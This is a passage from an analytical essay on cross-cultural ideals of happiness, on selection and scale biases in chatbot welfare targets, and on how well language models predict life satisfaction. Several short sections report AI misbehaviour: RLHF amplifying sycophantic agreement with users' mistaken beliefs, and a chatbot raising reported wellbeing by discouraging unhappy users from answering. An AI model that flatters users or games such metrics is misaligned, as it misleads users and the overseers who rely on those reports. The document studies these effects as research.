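- The gap also appeared when people wrote in a number of years instead of using a scale. With the magic pill, the median was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.
- People in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest ideals.
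- The two groups of cultures had similar ideals for society, such as how much morality or equality there should be.

The comparison with ideals for society is the most convincing, because the same people used the same 0 to 100 scale for both sets of questions. High ideals in Indonesia show only that Indonesians don't avoid high numbers, which is weak evidence about how people in Japan use the scale.

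The results agree with those of Krys and colleagues about East Asia but not about Europe or Latin America:

| Country | Ideal life satisfaction in the newer data of Krys and colleagues | Average ideal for the five goods in Hornsey and colleagues' second study |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Among the highest | 72 |
| Mexico | Fairly high | 84 |
| Brazil | Fairly low | 82 |
| South Korea | Among the lowest | 64 |
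| Japan | The lowest | 71 |

Germans set much higher ideals than Japanese people in one study and almost the same ideals in the other. The questions may explain this, because a German may think that a perfect person would be completely satisfied, yet not want a life without sadness. The average in the table also includes health and freedom, not just happiness. Still, a claim about which cultures want the most happiness shouldn't depend so heavily on the wording. Both studies support lower ideals in Japan and South Korea, but only one supports especially high ideals in Northwestern Europe.

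### Excitement and calm

People can also want different kinds of happiness. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes actual affect, which is how people feel, from ideal affect, which is how they would like to feel. Her questionnaire lists feelings such as "excited" and "calm". People rate how much they feel each one in a typical week, then how much they would ideally like to feel it.

In 2006, Tsai and two colleagues proposed that American culture encourages people to influence their surroundings, which takes energy, while East Asian cultures encourage them to adjust to others, which requires calm. They therefore predicted that European Americans would value excitement more and East Asians would value calm more. Their first studies supported both predictions.

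Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this again in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, pooling 124 datasets with 31,034 people. European Americans still valued excitement and similar feelings more than East Asians did, by 0.32 standard deviations, but they now valued calm more as well, by 0.15. Over the two decades of data, European Americans came to want slightly more calm, perhaps because they also reported feeling less calm and more distressed.

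The two groups differed most in how averse they were to feeling dull or sluggish, with East Asians less averse by 0.51 standard deviations. This fits less well with a simple contrast between excitement and calm than with the idea that East Asians accept a mixture of good and bad.

Preferences also vary within East Asia. South Koreans valued excitement more than Japanese people did by 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians overall. Latin American cultures also stress close social ties, but according to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, Latin Americans value excitement over calm because lively displays of good feeling help them form relationships.

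Most sets of feelings failed the test of equal intercepts across the three cultural groups that Tsai and colleagues compared. The researchers therefore expressed each answer relative to the person's own average. This corrects for a habit of giving high numbers to everything, but the adjusted scores measure which feelings people prefer, not how strongly they want to feel good overall. The raw scores gave a similar pattern.

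Ideal affect matters when researchers choose what to measure. The PANAS favours high-energy feelings and treats calm only as a lack of negative affect. In *Affective dynamics following immersive art in a Chinese context*, people's negative affect fell after they viewed an artwork, but their positive affect didn't reliably rise. If they wanted to feel calm, they may have got what they wanted, but a study that measured only positive affect would have found no benefit.

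### Happiness as one part of a good life

Krys and colleagues use the differences in ideals to argue for a new definition of subjective wellbeing. In what they call the narrow model, subjective wellbeing consists of life satisfaction, frequent pleasant feelings and few unpleasant ones. Meaning, harmony and spirituality count only if they improve one of these. In their broad model, happiness is one of several components, which influence each other and can vary in importance between people and cultures.

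The models give different results for someone who spends years caring for a sick parent and finds this exhausting but meaningful. In the narrow model, the meaning adds to the carer's wellbeing only if it raises their satisfaction or mood. In the broad model, the carer could be doing well overall despite being only moderately happy.

Krys and colleagues support the broad model with an analysis of 132 countries by Shigehiro Oishi and Diener, in which people in happier countries reported less meaning in life (a correlation of −0.33). This shows that a country's average satisfaction is a poor proxy for its average sense of meaning, but not that a person has to give up one to have the other.

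Their own data support the model less directly, because they measured ideals only for life satisfaction. A Japanese respondent who wants moderate satisfaction may want a lot of harmony, or may want moderate amounts of everything. The results of Hornsey and colleagues fit the second possibility better, since people in holistic cultures also chose less freedom and less health, though that study didn't ask about harmony either.

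Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida have developed a measure of what they call interdependent happiness, which covers getting on well with others, leading an ordinary life and having peace of mind. In the Association for Psychological Science article *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness*, Uchida explains that many people in Japan avoid seeking ever more happiness because doing so could harm others. They see one person's happiness as inseparable from that of the people around them.

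The choice of measure can change how countries compare. In *Personal Life Satisfaction as a Measure of Societal Happiness is an Individualistic Presumption* (2020), Krys and colleagues found that more individualist countries have higher average life satisfaction, but that this link mostly disappeared when they used measures built on collectivist ideas of happiness. So part of the apparent advantage of individualist countries may come from asking people about their own lives rather than, for example, how their families are doing.

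### Is a modest ideal good for the person who holds it?

A low stated ideal may reflect modesty, so it doesn't prove that more happiness would be bad for someone. People who think it greedy to ask for a perfect life have a reason to choose 70 for themselves, but no reason to hold back when they describe a good society. Hornsey and colleagues found this pattern, and they suggest that holistic cultures promote modesty about oneself in particular. They also acknowledge that people may find it harder to imagine an ideal society, which would make answers about society noisier.

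The question Krys and colleagues used raises a similar doubt. They concede that its phrase "the ideal or perfect person" may have made respondents think of how people ought to be, not how they themselves would like to be. Someone could believe that a good person is content with little and still wish for more.

Expectations may also matter, because people who have never had an easy life may not think to ask for one. In both datasets, people in less satisfied countries had lower ideals, and Hornsey and colleagues found that richer people chose higher ideals for themselves. The gap between holistic and other cultures was also wider among people with lower incomes. If poverty lowers ideals, a developer who treats those ideals as the goal would do less for the poorest people.

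People who report a high ideal, such as a German who says the ideal is "very happy", may also be repeating what their culture expects. Researchers could test for modesty by asking people what they would wish for a close friend, or by asking them to choose between happiness and other goods. Neither Krys and colleagues nor Hornsey and colleagues did this.

How much people's stated ideal level of happiness matters also depends on what welfare is. If a good life consists of pleasant feelings, people who want fewer of them are mistaken about their own interests. If it consists of fulfilled desires, a person's sincere and well-informed wish for moderate happiness is part of what determines their welfare, and making them happier than they wish to be doesn't improve their life.

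The disagreement is smaller for people who are well below their own ideal. Most respondents wanted to be more satisfied than they were, so a chatbot that helped them a little would be moving them in a direction they endorse. Even then, the help can be a problem if it makes them lose something they value more. A chatbot might advise a user to skip a tiring family obligation, and the user might report higher satisfaction a week later. If skipping it damaged family harmony, which the user values more than satisfaction, the higher score would not reflect that loss.

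## How both errors enter a learned welfare target

A provider might train a model on its users' follow-up answers, then use the model's predictions to decide how its chatbot should behave. People who never reply have no influence on those predictions, and people who use the scale differently have too much or too little. Nobody appears to have traced both errors through a working welfare model, so the two-group example below is a derivation with invented numbers. Researchers have, however, observed several of its steps in video recommendation and chatbot training.

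### What the model learns

A model that predicts a number usually learns by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual answers. Take all the participants who share the same traits *x*, such as their age and the kind of conversation they had. If the model predicts *m* for them, its average squared error is

Var(*Y* | *x*, *S* = 1) + (E[*Y* | *x*, *S* = 1] − *m*)²

where, as before, *Y* is a person's report and *S* = 1 for people who answer. The first term is the variance of the answers, which no choice of *m* can change. The second term is zero only when *m* is the average answer. With enough data, a flexible model therefore learns E[*Y* | *x*, *S* = 1], the average report among participants with those traits. The provider wants E[*W* | *x*], the average welfare of everybody with those traits.

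The gap between the two splits into a selection part and a scale part:

selection part = E[*W* | *x*, *S* = 1] − E[*W* | *x*]

scale part = E[*Y* | *x*, *S* = 1] − E[*W* | *x*, *S* = 1]

The selection part is how much participants' welfare differs from everyone's, and the scale part is how much participants' reports differ from their own welfare. The two always add up to the whole gap. The scale part becomes more specific if reports follow a straight line, as in the invariance tests:

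*Y* = *ν* + *λW* + *ε*

If the intercept *ν* and the loading *λ* are the same for everyone with traits *x*, and the error *ε* averages zero among participants, the scale part is *ν* + (*λ* − 1) × E[*W* | *x*, *S* = 1]. Welfare has no natural unit, so researchers have to treat one group's scale as the standard, with an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1.

Video platforms already train models on survey answers from the few users who respond, although the surveys ask about videos rather than users' lives. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese company Kuaishou uses to rank short videos. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which makes at most one answer per 10,000 views. The question appears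 only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so the app never asks people who swipe away sooner. Li and colleagues still describe the answers as reflecting users' true satisfaction.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) at TikTok try to correct for selection in *USM*. They noticed that some users were much more willing to answer surveys than others, so they trained a second model to estimate each user's chance of answering, partly from how many surveys the user had answered before. They then gave more weight to answers from people who seldom reply. This addresses only selection, so an "I like it" from a user who clicks it for any tolerable video still counts the same as one from a user who reserves it for favourites.

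Providers can't avoid selection by watching behaviour instead of asking questions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that chatbot users often copy a good answer when they are looking something up, but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are. A model that treated copying as a sign of satisfaction would wrongly learn that people dislike conversation.

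### One policy, two groups

Suppose the provider is considering a new policy, under which its chatbot encourages users to put their own plans ahead of family obligations. The policy raises welfare by 1 point in group A and lowers it by 1.5 points in group B. The groups are equal in size, so the true average effect is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.25

But 90% of the people who answer the follow-up are in A. Even if everyone reports accurately, the estimated effect is

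0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1.5) = +0.75

Now suppose that B's loading is 0.5, so people in B report their loss of 1.5 points as a loss of 0.75. The estimate rises to +0.825. The provider could weight the answers so that each group counts equally, but the estimate would still have the wrong sign:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.75) = +0.125

| Weight on B's answers | Estimate if B's loading is 1 | Estimate if B's loading is 0.5 |
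|---|---|---|
| 10%, as collected | +0.75 | +0.825 |
| 50%, as in the population | −0.25 | +0.125 |

In the data as collected, selection accounts for 1.0 of the total error of 1.075, and the unequal scales account for 0.075. The scale error is this small only because so few people in B answered. Weighting gives more influence to their answers, which understate the loss, and so increases the scale error to 0.375.

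Weighting can't correct for unequal scales because it only changes how much each answer counts. A researcher who knew B's loading could double B's reported changes, and weighting would then give the correct −0.25. But they couldn't work out the loading just from knowing who took part.

A loading of 0.5 for a whole group is a deliberately large difference. With equal weights, the estimate has the right sign whenever B's loading is above two-thirds. The loading must be higher when gains and losses nearly balance. If B's true loss were 1.1 points, any loading below 0.91 would make a slightly harmful policy look beneficial.

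The nearly equal loadings in the 65-nation study are reassuring, but they don't rule out a habit that shrinks all of a group's answers by the same factor. Just as an invariance test can't detect a uniform shift, it can't detect such a habit, because halving every loading produces the same answers as halving the variation in people's satisfaction.

### Telling the model where people live

A model that isn't given a user's group predicts +0.825 for everyone, including people in B who would lose 1.5 points. If it is given the group and has enough answers from both, it predicts +1 for A and −0.75 for B. The number of people who answered in each group no longer distorts these predictions, though selection within each group still can.

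If the chatbot can behave differently in each group, this knowledge solves most of the problem. The provider would adopt the policy in A and not in B. B's loading wouldn't affect that choice, because it halves the measured loss without turning it into a gain. Anderson and colleagues recommend comparing results across groups, and here even a crude comparison would show that the policy harms B.

The scale error matters again when the provider has to make one decision for both groups or choose which group to help. Suppose one fault lowers the welfare of people in A by 1 point, another lowers the welfare of people in B by 1.5, and the provider can fix only one. People would report losses of 1 in A and 0.75 in B, so the provider would fix the fault affecting A, even though it does less harm.

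Differences in intercepts cause another kind of error. Suppose people in B report lower numbers than equally well-off people in A and are more likely to live with their parents. A model without information about groups may learn that living with parents lowers welfare. A model with that information can instead attribute the difference to living in B, and will predict that life there is worse. Neither model can learn that the difference lies in how people answer.

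Group membership is also a crude guide to how an individual uses a scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100 for PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. Raj fitted a straight line for each person to predict their scores from a reward model's scores, then pulled the slopes and intercepts of people with few ratings towards the average. The typical prediction error was 23.3 points, compared with 25.5 when one line was used for everybody. Six characteristics, including region and education, explained very little of the differences between people's lines. The only clear link was between gender and the intercept, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

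These differences were observed in how people rate text, not in how they rate their lives. Some may also reflect real taste, since a person who gives low scores may dislike what chatbots write.

### Comparing people with themselves

If the same person answers before and after a change, the difference between the two answers is

*Y*₂ − *Y*₁ = *λ*(*W*₂ − *W*₁) + (*ε*₂ − *ε*₁)

The intercept and any constant difference in welfare between participants and other people cancel out, but the loading and any difference in the policy's effect on the two groups remain.

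The two-group example already uses changes, so this method does not remove its errors. A provider that trained on levels of satisfaction would also have to account for B's intercept. Suppose that welfare in B averages 6 overall and 6.5 among participants, and that B's intercept is 2.8. With a loading of 0.5, participants report 6.05 on average, very close to B's true average of 6. Perfect weighting would lower the average report to 5.8, which is further from the truth, because the selection error had been offsetting the scale error.

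Estimates based on changes are still wrong if the chatbot alters how people use the scale, or if the policy affects who answers the second time. For example, if half the people in B lose 2.5 points and half lose 0.5, but only those who lost 0.5 reply afterwards, they report a loss of 0.25 and the weighted estimate rises from +0.125 to +0.375.

A researcher could try to remove the loading by dividing each person's change by the usual spread of that person's answers. If people in B halve every change, their spread is halved too, and the division restores the true size of the loss. But some people have a small spread because their lives are steady, and the correction would exaggerate their changes.

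Another option is to ask people which of two outcomes they prefer, which doesn't require them to use numbers, but their choices don't show how strong their preferences are. If 55% of people were in A and everyone chose what was better for them, the policy would win by 55 to 45, although its average effect would be −0.125.

People choose less consistently when the options are close, so the frequency of their choices carries some information about how much better one option is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that this information is not enough to guarantee high average utility. In their model, utility runs from 0 to 1, and a number *β* measures how sharply choices respond to it. At *β* = 10, someone picks an option that is better by 0.2 about 88% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can then guarantee more than about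 a fifth of the best achievable average utility. The usual method, which fits one reward model to everybody as a single "mythical user", has a worse guarantee. Depending on how developers choose the pairs that people compare, it can fail to guarantee any fixed share of that best average. These are worst-case results, and typical losses may be much smaller.

### Choosing the action with the highest estimate

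A provider that uses a learned welfare target will compare many possible actions and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even when the errors average zero, that estimate tends to be too high, because picking the highest favors actions whose welfare was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. In its example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, the average shortfall would be about 2.5.

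An error that is the same for every option does no harm here, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). Only errors that differ between options matter. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that, if extreme errors are rare enough, the loss from picking the wrong option grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, a bound that rises slowly but without limit.

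In the two-group example, the errors differ systematically between options. If a policy changes welfare by *a* in group A and *b* in group B, its true average effect is 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. The model trained on the data as collected, without group labels, learns 0.9*a* + 0.05*b*, because B provides 10% of the answers and reports only half of each change. It therefore counts one point of welfare in A as much as 18 points in B. Weighting reduces this ratio to two to one.

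Suppose the provider compares many policies. Their effects in each group follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and policies that help A tend to hurt B (a correlation of −0.5). The table shows the expected effects of the policy with the highest estimate.

| Policies compared | Estimated average effect | True effect in A | True effect in B | True average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
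| 10 | +1.3 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| 100 | +2.2 | +2.5 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 | +2.8 | +3.2 | −1.5 | +0.9 |

As the provider compares more policies, people in B lose more and the estimate overstates the benefit by more. The true average still rises, but by much less than it would with a better target. Choosing among 100 policies by their true average effect would raise welfare by about 1.3 points in both groups.

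Researchers have observed a similar effect in chatbots that agree with users' mistaken beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) used public reward models to score responses that either agreed with a user's mistaken belief or corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of responses grew, and less common on the others. They also prove that optimization makes a behaviour more common when it is associated with higher reward among the original chatbot's responses. Optimizing for a welfare target would likewise reinforce any habit that raises the welfare reported by the people who answer.

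Training can considerably amplify a small bias in raters' judgements. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider whether stress changes which responses paid raters prefer. If stress affects 20% of judgements and, in those, makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a very reassuring response, that response's overall chance of winning rises from 50% to 53%. This adds about 0.12 to its advantage in the reward model. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the chatbot's odds of giving the reassuring response rise by a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk emphasize that the bias is a hypothesis and that nobody has measured its size.

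Unequal scales may also make optimization less stable. In a test by Raj, training a chatbot against uncorrected reward scores failed once the chatbot had moved a certain distance from its original behaviour, while training against scores corrected for raters' slopes and intercepts did not fail.

The standard protection is to limit how far the chatbot can move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how strict the limit should be, using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of either the distance allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would therefore raise the data's ceiling on improvement by only about 41%.

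In those experiments, the same judge supplied the comparisons and scored the final results, so there was no selection and no difference in scale between the two. With a biased target, a strict limit reduces the damage but leaves the bias in place. In the table, comparing 10 policies instead of 1,000 roughly halves B's loss, but it also halves the average benefit.

### How the system changes who answers

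A chatbot that suits some users better than others can also change who provides the next round of data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models a system whose users are more likely to leave if it serves them badly. The developers retrain it on data from those who stay, so it fits the majority better and the minority worse, and more of the minority leave. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) describes an earlier result of this kind, in which a model with high overall accuracy is inaccurate for minority groups, who then leave.

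In the two-group example, suppose that 95% of participants in A and 70% of those in B keep answering from one round to the next. After three rounds, B's share of the answers falls from 10% to about 4%, and the estimated effect of the policy rises from +0.825 to +0.93. The provider would see its results improve even though the policy affects people as before. Weighting could restore B's share as long as some of its members still answer, but those who remain are probably the ones the policy has harmed least.

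There is some evidence that dissatisfied users leave without complaining. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used deep learning to predict the missing ratings for a company's customer service chats and found that most people who gave no rating had probably been dissatisfied. But the model had learned from people who did give ratings, so its predictions for the others are uncertain. Very angry customers may be more likely to give a rating than mildly unhappy ones, which would push the average rating down rather than up.

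A chatbot could also raise the average wellbeing report by making unhappy people less likely to answer, even though nobody is better off. This requires no intention to deceive, because training on average reports will favour a style of conversation that discourages unhappy users from answering. No published study appears to have observed this with wellbeing reports, but the developers of Ash found a similar effect in simulated conversations, where signs of distress fell because users disclosed less.

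### Why held-out answers don't reveal the problem

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning answers they kept out of the training. YouTube does this with surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It trains a model on the replies to predict how everyone would answer, then compares the predictions with replies it held back. This test measures

E[(*Y* − prediction)² | *S* = 1]

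which depends only on the reports of people who answered. It contains neither their welfare nor anything about the people who stayed silent.

In the two-group example, 90% of the held-out answers also come from A, and people in B again report half their loss, so the average effect in the held-out data is +0.825, as the model predicted. The data would look the same if B's loading were 1 and its people actually lost only 0.75 points. In that case the true average effect would be +0.125 and the policy would be worth adopting. A larger test set can't distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same answers.

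Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk identify the same weakness in tests of reward models. If stress has changed the raters' judgements, held-out judgements from the same raters contain the same bias, so a model that has learned the bias scores well. They propose auditing the chatbot's behaviour instead. Their protocol, which they have not yet run, uses 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, to check whether a chatbot is unusually quick to validate users in distress. They acknowledge that a positive result wouldn't show that the raters' stress was the cause. A similar audit of a welfare model could check whether its advice favours habits that suit the people who answer, but it couldn't show how those habits affect everyone else.

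Some tests can't detect scale errors even among the people who did answer. Raj's corrections made predicted scores more accurate, but the model predicted 68.3% of preferences correctly both before and after. Multiplying a person's predicted scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two responses scores higher. A provider that tests only whether its model ranks outcomes correctly for each person will therefore miss differences in slopes and intercepts.

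Training several models and trusting them where they agree doesn't solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If the true value of an option were one point lower and every model overrated it by one point more, the scores and the disagreements between models would be the same. Models trained on the same volunteers are likely to share such errors.

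The provider therefore needs information from outside its volunteer data, and a different kind for each error. It could interview a random sample of the users who never replied. If most of them agreed to talk, this would correct the shares of A and B and lower the estimate from +0.825 to +0.125. But the interviewers would use the same scale, so people in B would still report only half their loss. To discover that the policy does more harm than good, the provider would also need evidence of how each group uses the scale, such as how people in both groups rate the same grey circles.

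## How well language models predict life satisfaction in different countries

Interviewing people who don't reply to surveys is expensive, and many poor countries have no good wellbeing data. A language model might be a cheap substitute. Its training text includes decades of research and everyday talk about what makes people satisfied, so a researcher could describe a person to the model and ask how satisfied that person is with life.

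### 64,000 people in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested how well four language models could predict the life satisfaction of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries. The researchers turned each respondent's country and answers on up to 46 other topics, such as income, health and religion, into a short profile. They then had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini rate the person's life satisfaction from that profile. The study first appeared in July 2025 as *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, and PNAS published it that November.

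An ordinary regression fitted to 80% of the respondents and tested on the rest was off by 1.37 points on average. The language models were off by 1.57 (GPT and Llama) to 1.80 (Gemma). The survey answers had a standard deviation of 2.28, so guessing the average for everyone would be off by about 1.8 if the answers followed a bell curve. By this rough standard, GPT and Llama improved on guessing the average by a little over half as much as the regression did, and Gemma barely improved on it. Part of Gemma's error came from predicting too low overall, with an average of 6.0 compared to the true average of 7.0.

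Every method made its largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction 4 or lower, and the language models did worst here. Their predictions were bunched together, with standard deviations of only 1.07 to 1.36.

Some bunching is unavoidable. People with identical profiles give different answers, so even a perfect model would predict the average for each profile, and its predictions would vary less than the answers do. But a regression run on those perfect predictions would still find the same effects of income, education and country as one run on the answers. The language models' predictions did not pass this test:

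- They understated how much satisfaction rises with income and with a feeling of freedom.
- They exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and the importance of living in a democracy to people's satisfaction.
- GPT, Llama and Gemma predicted a strong benefit from education, which has little effect in the survey once income and similar traits are taken into account. Claude mostly avoided this error.

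The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, the survey's country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions typically ranged from 0.5 below to 0.5 above, and Llama's from only 0.2 below to 0.2 above. The models placed Mexico, Colombia and Peru, which score high in the survey, near or below the United States. They placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which score lowest, only slightly below average.

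The models' errors were larger in countries that were poorer, more unequal and less connected to the internet. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. But the models' predictions bunch close to 7, which could produce part of the pattern by itself, since such predictions will be furthest off where many people are dissatisfied. The results for income fit the training-text explanation better. In the survey, satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but all four models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere.

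### Unicorns, dinosaurs and a supplied fact

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models rely on how closely words are related. To test this, they invented predictors of life satisfaction and arranged them in series of seven. One series started with listening to unicorn voices and ended with having a dinosaur companion, with steps such as "detect whispers from fairy friends" in between. They gave the models fabricated research papers that linked one end of the series to higher satisfaction and the other end to lower satisfaction but didn't mention the five steps in between.

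GPT, Gemma and Llama nevertheless changed their predictions gradually along the whole series. When the papers reversed the two effects, the gradient reversed too. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no gradient. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from chance.

The experiment shows that these models extend a finding to things described in similar words. That isn't always a mistake, because a person who believed the unicorn paper might also expect fairies to help. The experiment didn't examine the errors about education and income, so it doesn't show that word similarity caused them.

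Claude had wrongly predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were at least as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances. The researchers tried to correct this error by adding a sentence to the prompt stating that people in sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower life satisfaction. Claude's predictions for all four countries then fell below the American level but stayed above the survey averages. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, although the sentence didn't mention them. The correction required knowing the survey result in advance, so it can't help with a country about which nothing is known.

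### Was the test fair?

The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to the answers of about 51,000 other respondents, while the language models were given none. The comparison is fair for a researcher who already has survey data and wants the best predictions. It is less informative about an unsurveyed country, where the regression would have no local answers to learn from either. A better test there would be to fit the regression to 63 countries and use it to predict life satisfaction in the 64th.

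A smaller problem is that the survey's scale runs from 1 to 10, while the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 10. A model that correctly placed someone two-thirds of the way up would answer 6.7, and the researchers would compare this with a survey answer of 7.

The survey answers are also an uncertain standard for judging the models, because life satisfaction scores are not fully comparable across countries. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the differences between countries are real because they recur in repeated surveys, but a national habit of giving high or low numbers would recur too. The models' averages differ less between countries than people's answers do, but it is unknown whether this makes them a worse measure of welfare.

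The survey data for Iraq may be faulty. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, noticed that many Iraqis in the same wave of the survey have nearly identical numbers for life satisfaction and for income. If that is a recording error, part of the models' apparent error about Iraq comes from the survey data.

### Models from 2026

In September 2026, Powdthavee gave similar profiles of 93,901 respondents in 66 countries to six models newer than the four in the original study, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This time, the models used the survey's own scale.

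The newer models' predictions still varied less than the survey answers. Among people at the same income level, the answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17, compared with 1.64 for Gemini's predictions and 0.86 to 1.02 for the other five models'. In the survey, each step up a ten-step income scale went with 0.22 points more satisfaction. In the models' predictions, it went with 0.24 to 0.28 points more, so the models now slightly overstated the association with income. That doesn't prove that the earlier error has gone, because only the earlier study adjusted for health, education and other traits.

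Life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer people, and all six models' predictions showed the same pattern. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles given to Claude, the pattern barely changed, so Claude could evidently reproduce it from other details, such as people's jobs and whether they had gone without food.

Powdthavee doesn't report average satisfaction by country or the typical size of the errors, so it's unclear whether newer models still make countries look too similar. Three of the six models ran with reasoning turned off, so the results may understate what they can do.

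### What the country's name contributes

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) examined which parts of a profile matter. Wang simulated 685 respondents to the European Social Survey in each of 30 countries and asked these "silicon samples" 42 questions, including how happy they were and how satisfied they were with life.

When the profile gave only age and sex, the simulated country averages had no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03 across the questions). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and giving only the name worked just as well. Further details about politics, education or income did not consistently improve the results. This is compatible with the finding that models flatten national differences, because Wang's models put countries in roughly the right order but much too close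 together.

The simulated individuals were far less realistic than the country averages. Within a country, the correlation between a simulated answer and the real person's answer was close to zero for most questions and about 0.14 for happiness and life satisfaction. A regression on five demographic traits typically reached 0.21.

On questions where a high number meant "less" or "disagree", the models often ranked countries backwards until Wang described the ends of the scale in words.

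Wang then compared the models with a method that uses no AI and estimates a country's average life satisfaction from that of its neighbours. This method ranked countries about as well, and its estimates were much closer to the actual averages. Its typical error was equivalent to about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.8 for the model. Both of Wang's language models were small, and larger ones may do better. The neighbour method also benefits from Europe's many surveys and would be less reliable in a region where few countries have any.

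In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer 68 questions about work as if they were particular people from a sample of 263 Lithuanian employees. The models usually got the direction of relationships between variables right. But the best of them scored 0.81 on an overall index of similarity to the human data, no better than a statistical model fitted to other respondents (0.82).

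In the same study, a predictor trained on real employees explained 28% of the variation in other employees' answers, but predictors trained on simulated employees' answers did worse, on average, than guessing the same value for everybody. The questions were about work rather than life satisfaction, but a developer who trained a welfare model on simulated users would run a similar risk.

### Wellbeing expressed online

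Another way to avoid surveys is to infer wellbeing from what people write. In *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (November 2026), Iacus, Porro and Qi used an index built from about 10 billion geolocated tweets that language models had classified. They estimated one latent variable from the tweets and another from survey answers, then correlated the two across countries.

| Subject | Survey | Countries | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
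|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental and subjective wellbeing | World Values Survey | 30 | 0.25 | −0.08 to 0.58 |
| Religion | World Values Survey | 30 | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |
| Pain and physical limitations | European Social Survey | 32 | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |

With a correlation of 0.25, each measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, and the true correlation could be zero. The estimate also depends on which countries are included, and rises to 0.41 without Greece. The result for physical problems is also sensitive to the method, and fell to 0.23 when the researchers used separate years instead of one average per country.

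The online measures agreed very closely with each other. Countries with many happy tweets also had many satisfied ones and few anxious or depressed ones. But a country could show this pattern because its people prefer to sound cheerful in public, whatever they feel.

Iacus and colleagues suggest that the online and survey measures of wellbeing matched weakly because they covered different things. The online measure included anxiety and depression, and the survey measure included a sense of control over one's life. This probably explains some of the gap, but both measures included happiness and life satisfaction. The two sources also cover different people, since those who share their location on Twitter are a small, mostly urban group. Iacus and colleagues conclude that the index can complement surveys but not replace them.

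### Filling the gaps

Models do better at some related tasks. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves, and GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger report that models predict well how willing people in 125 countries think others are to pay towards climate action. But the first result covers only the United States, which is very well represented in training text, and the second isn't about wellbeing.

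Surveys often lack only some of a respondent's answers, and these gaps are easier to fill. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, deleted half the answers to questions in American and German surveys and had language models fill them in. They compared the results with multiple imputation, the standard statistical method, which fills each gap several times to reflect uncertainty. The best language model approach showed the model up to 100 similar respondents who had answered. It did at best about as well as multiple imputation and used at least 100 times as much computing power.

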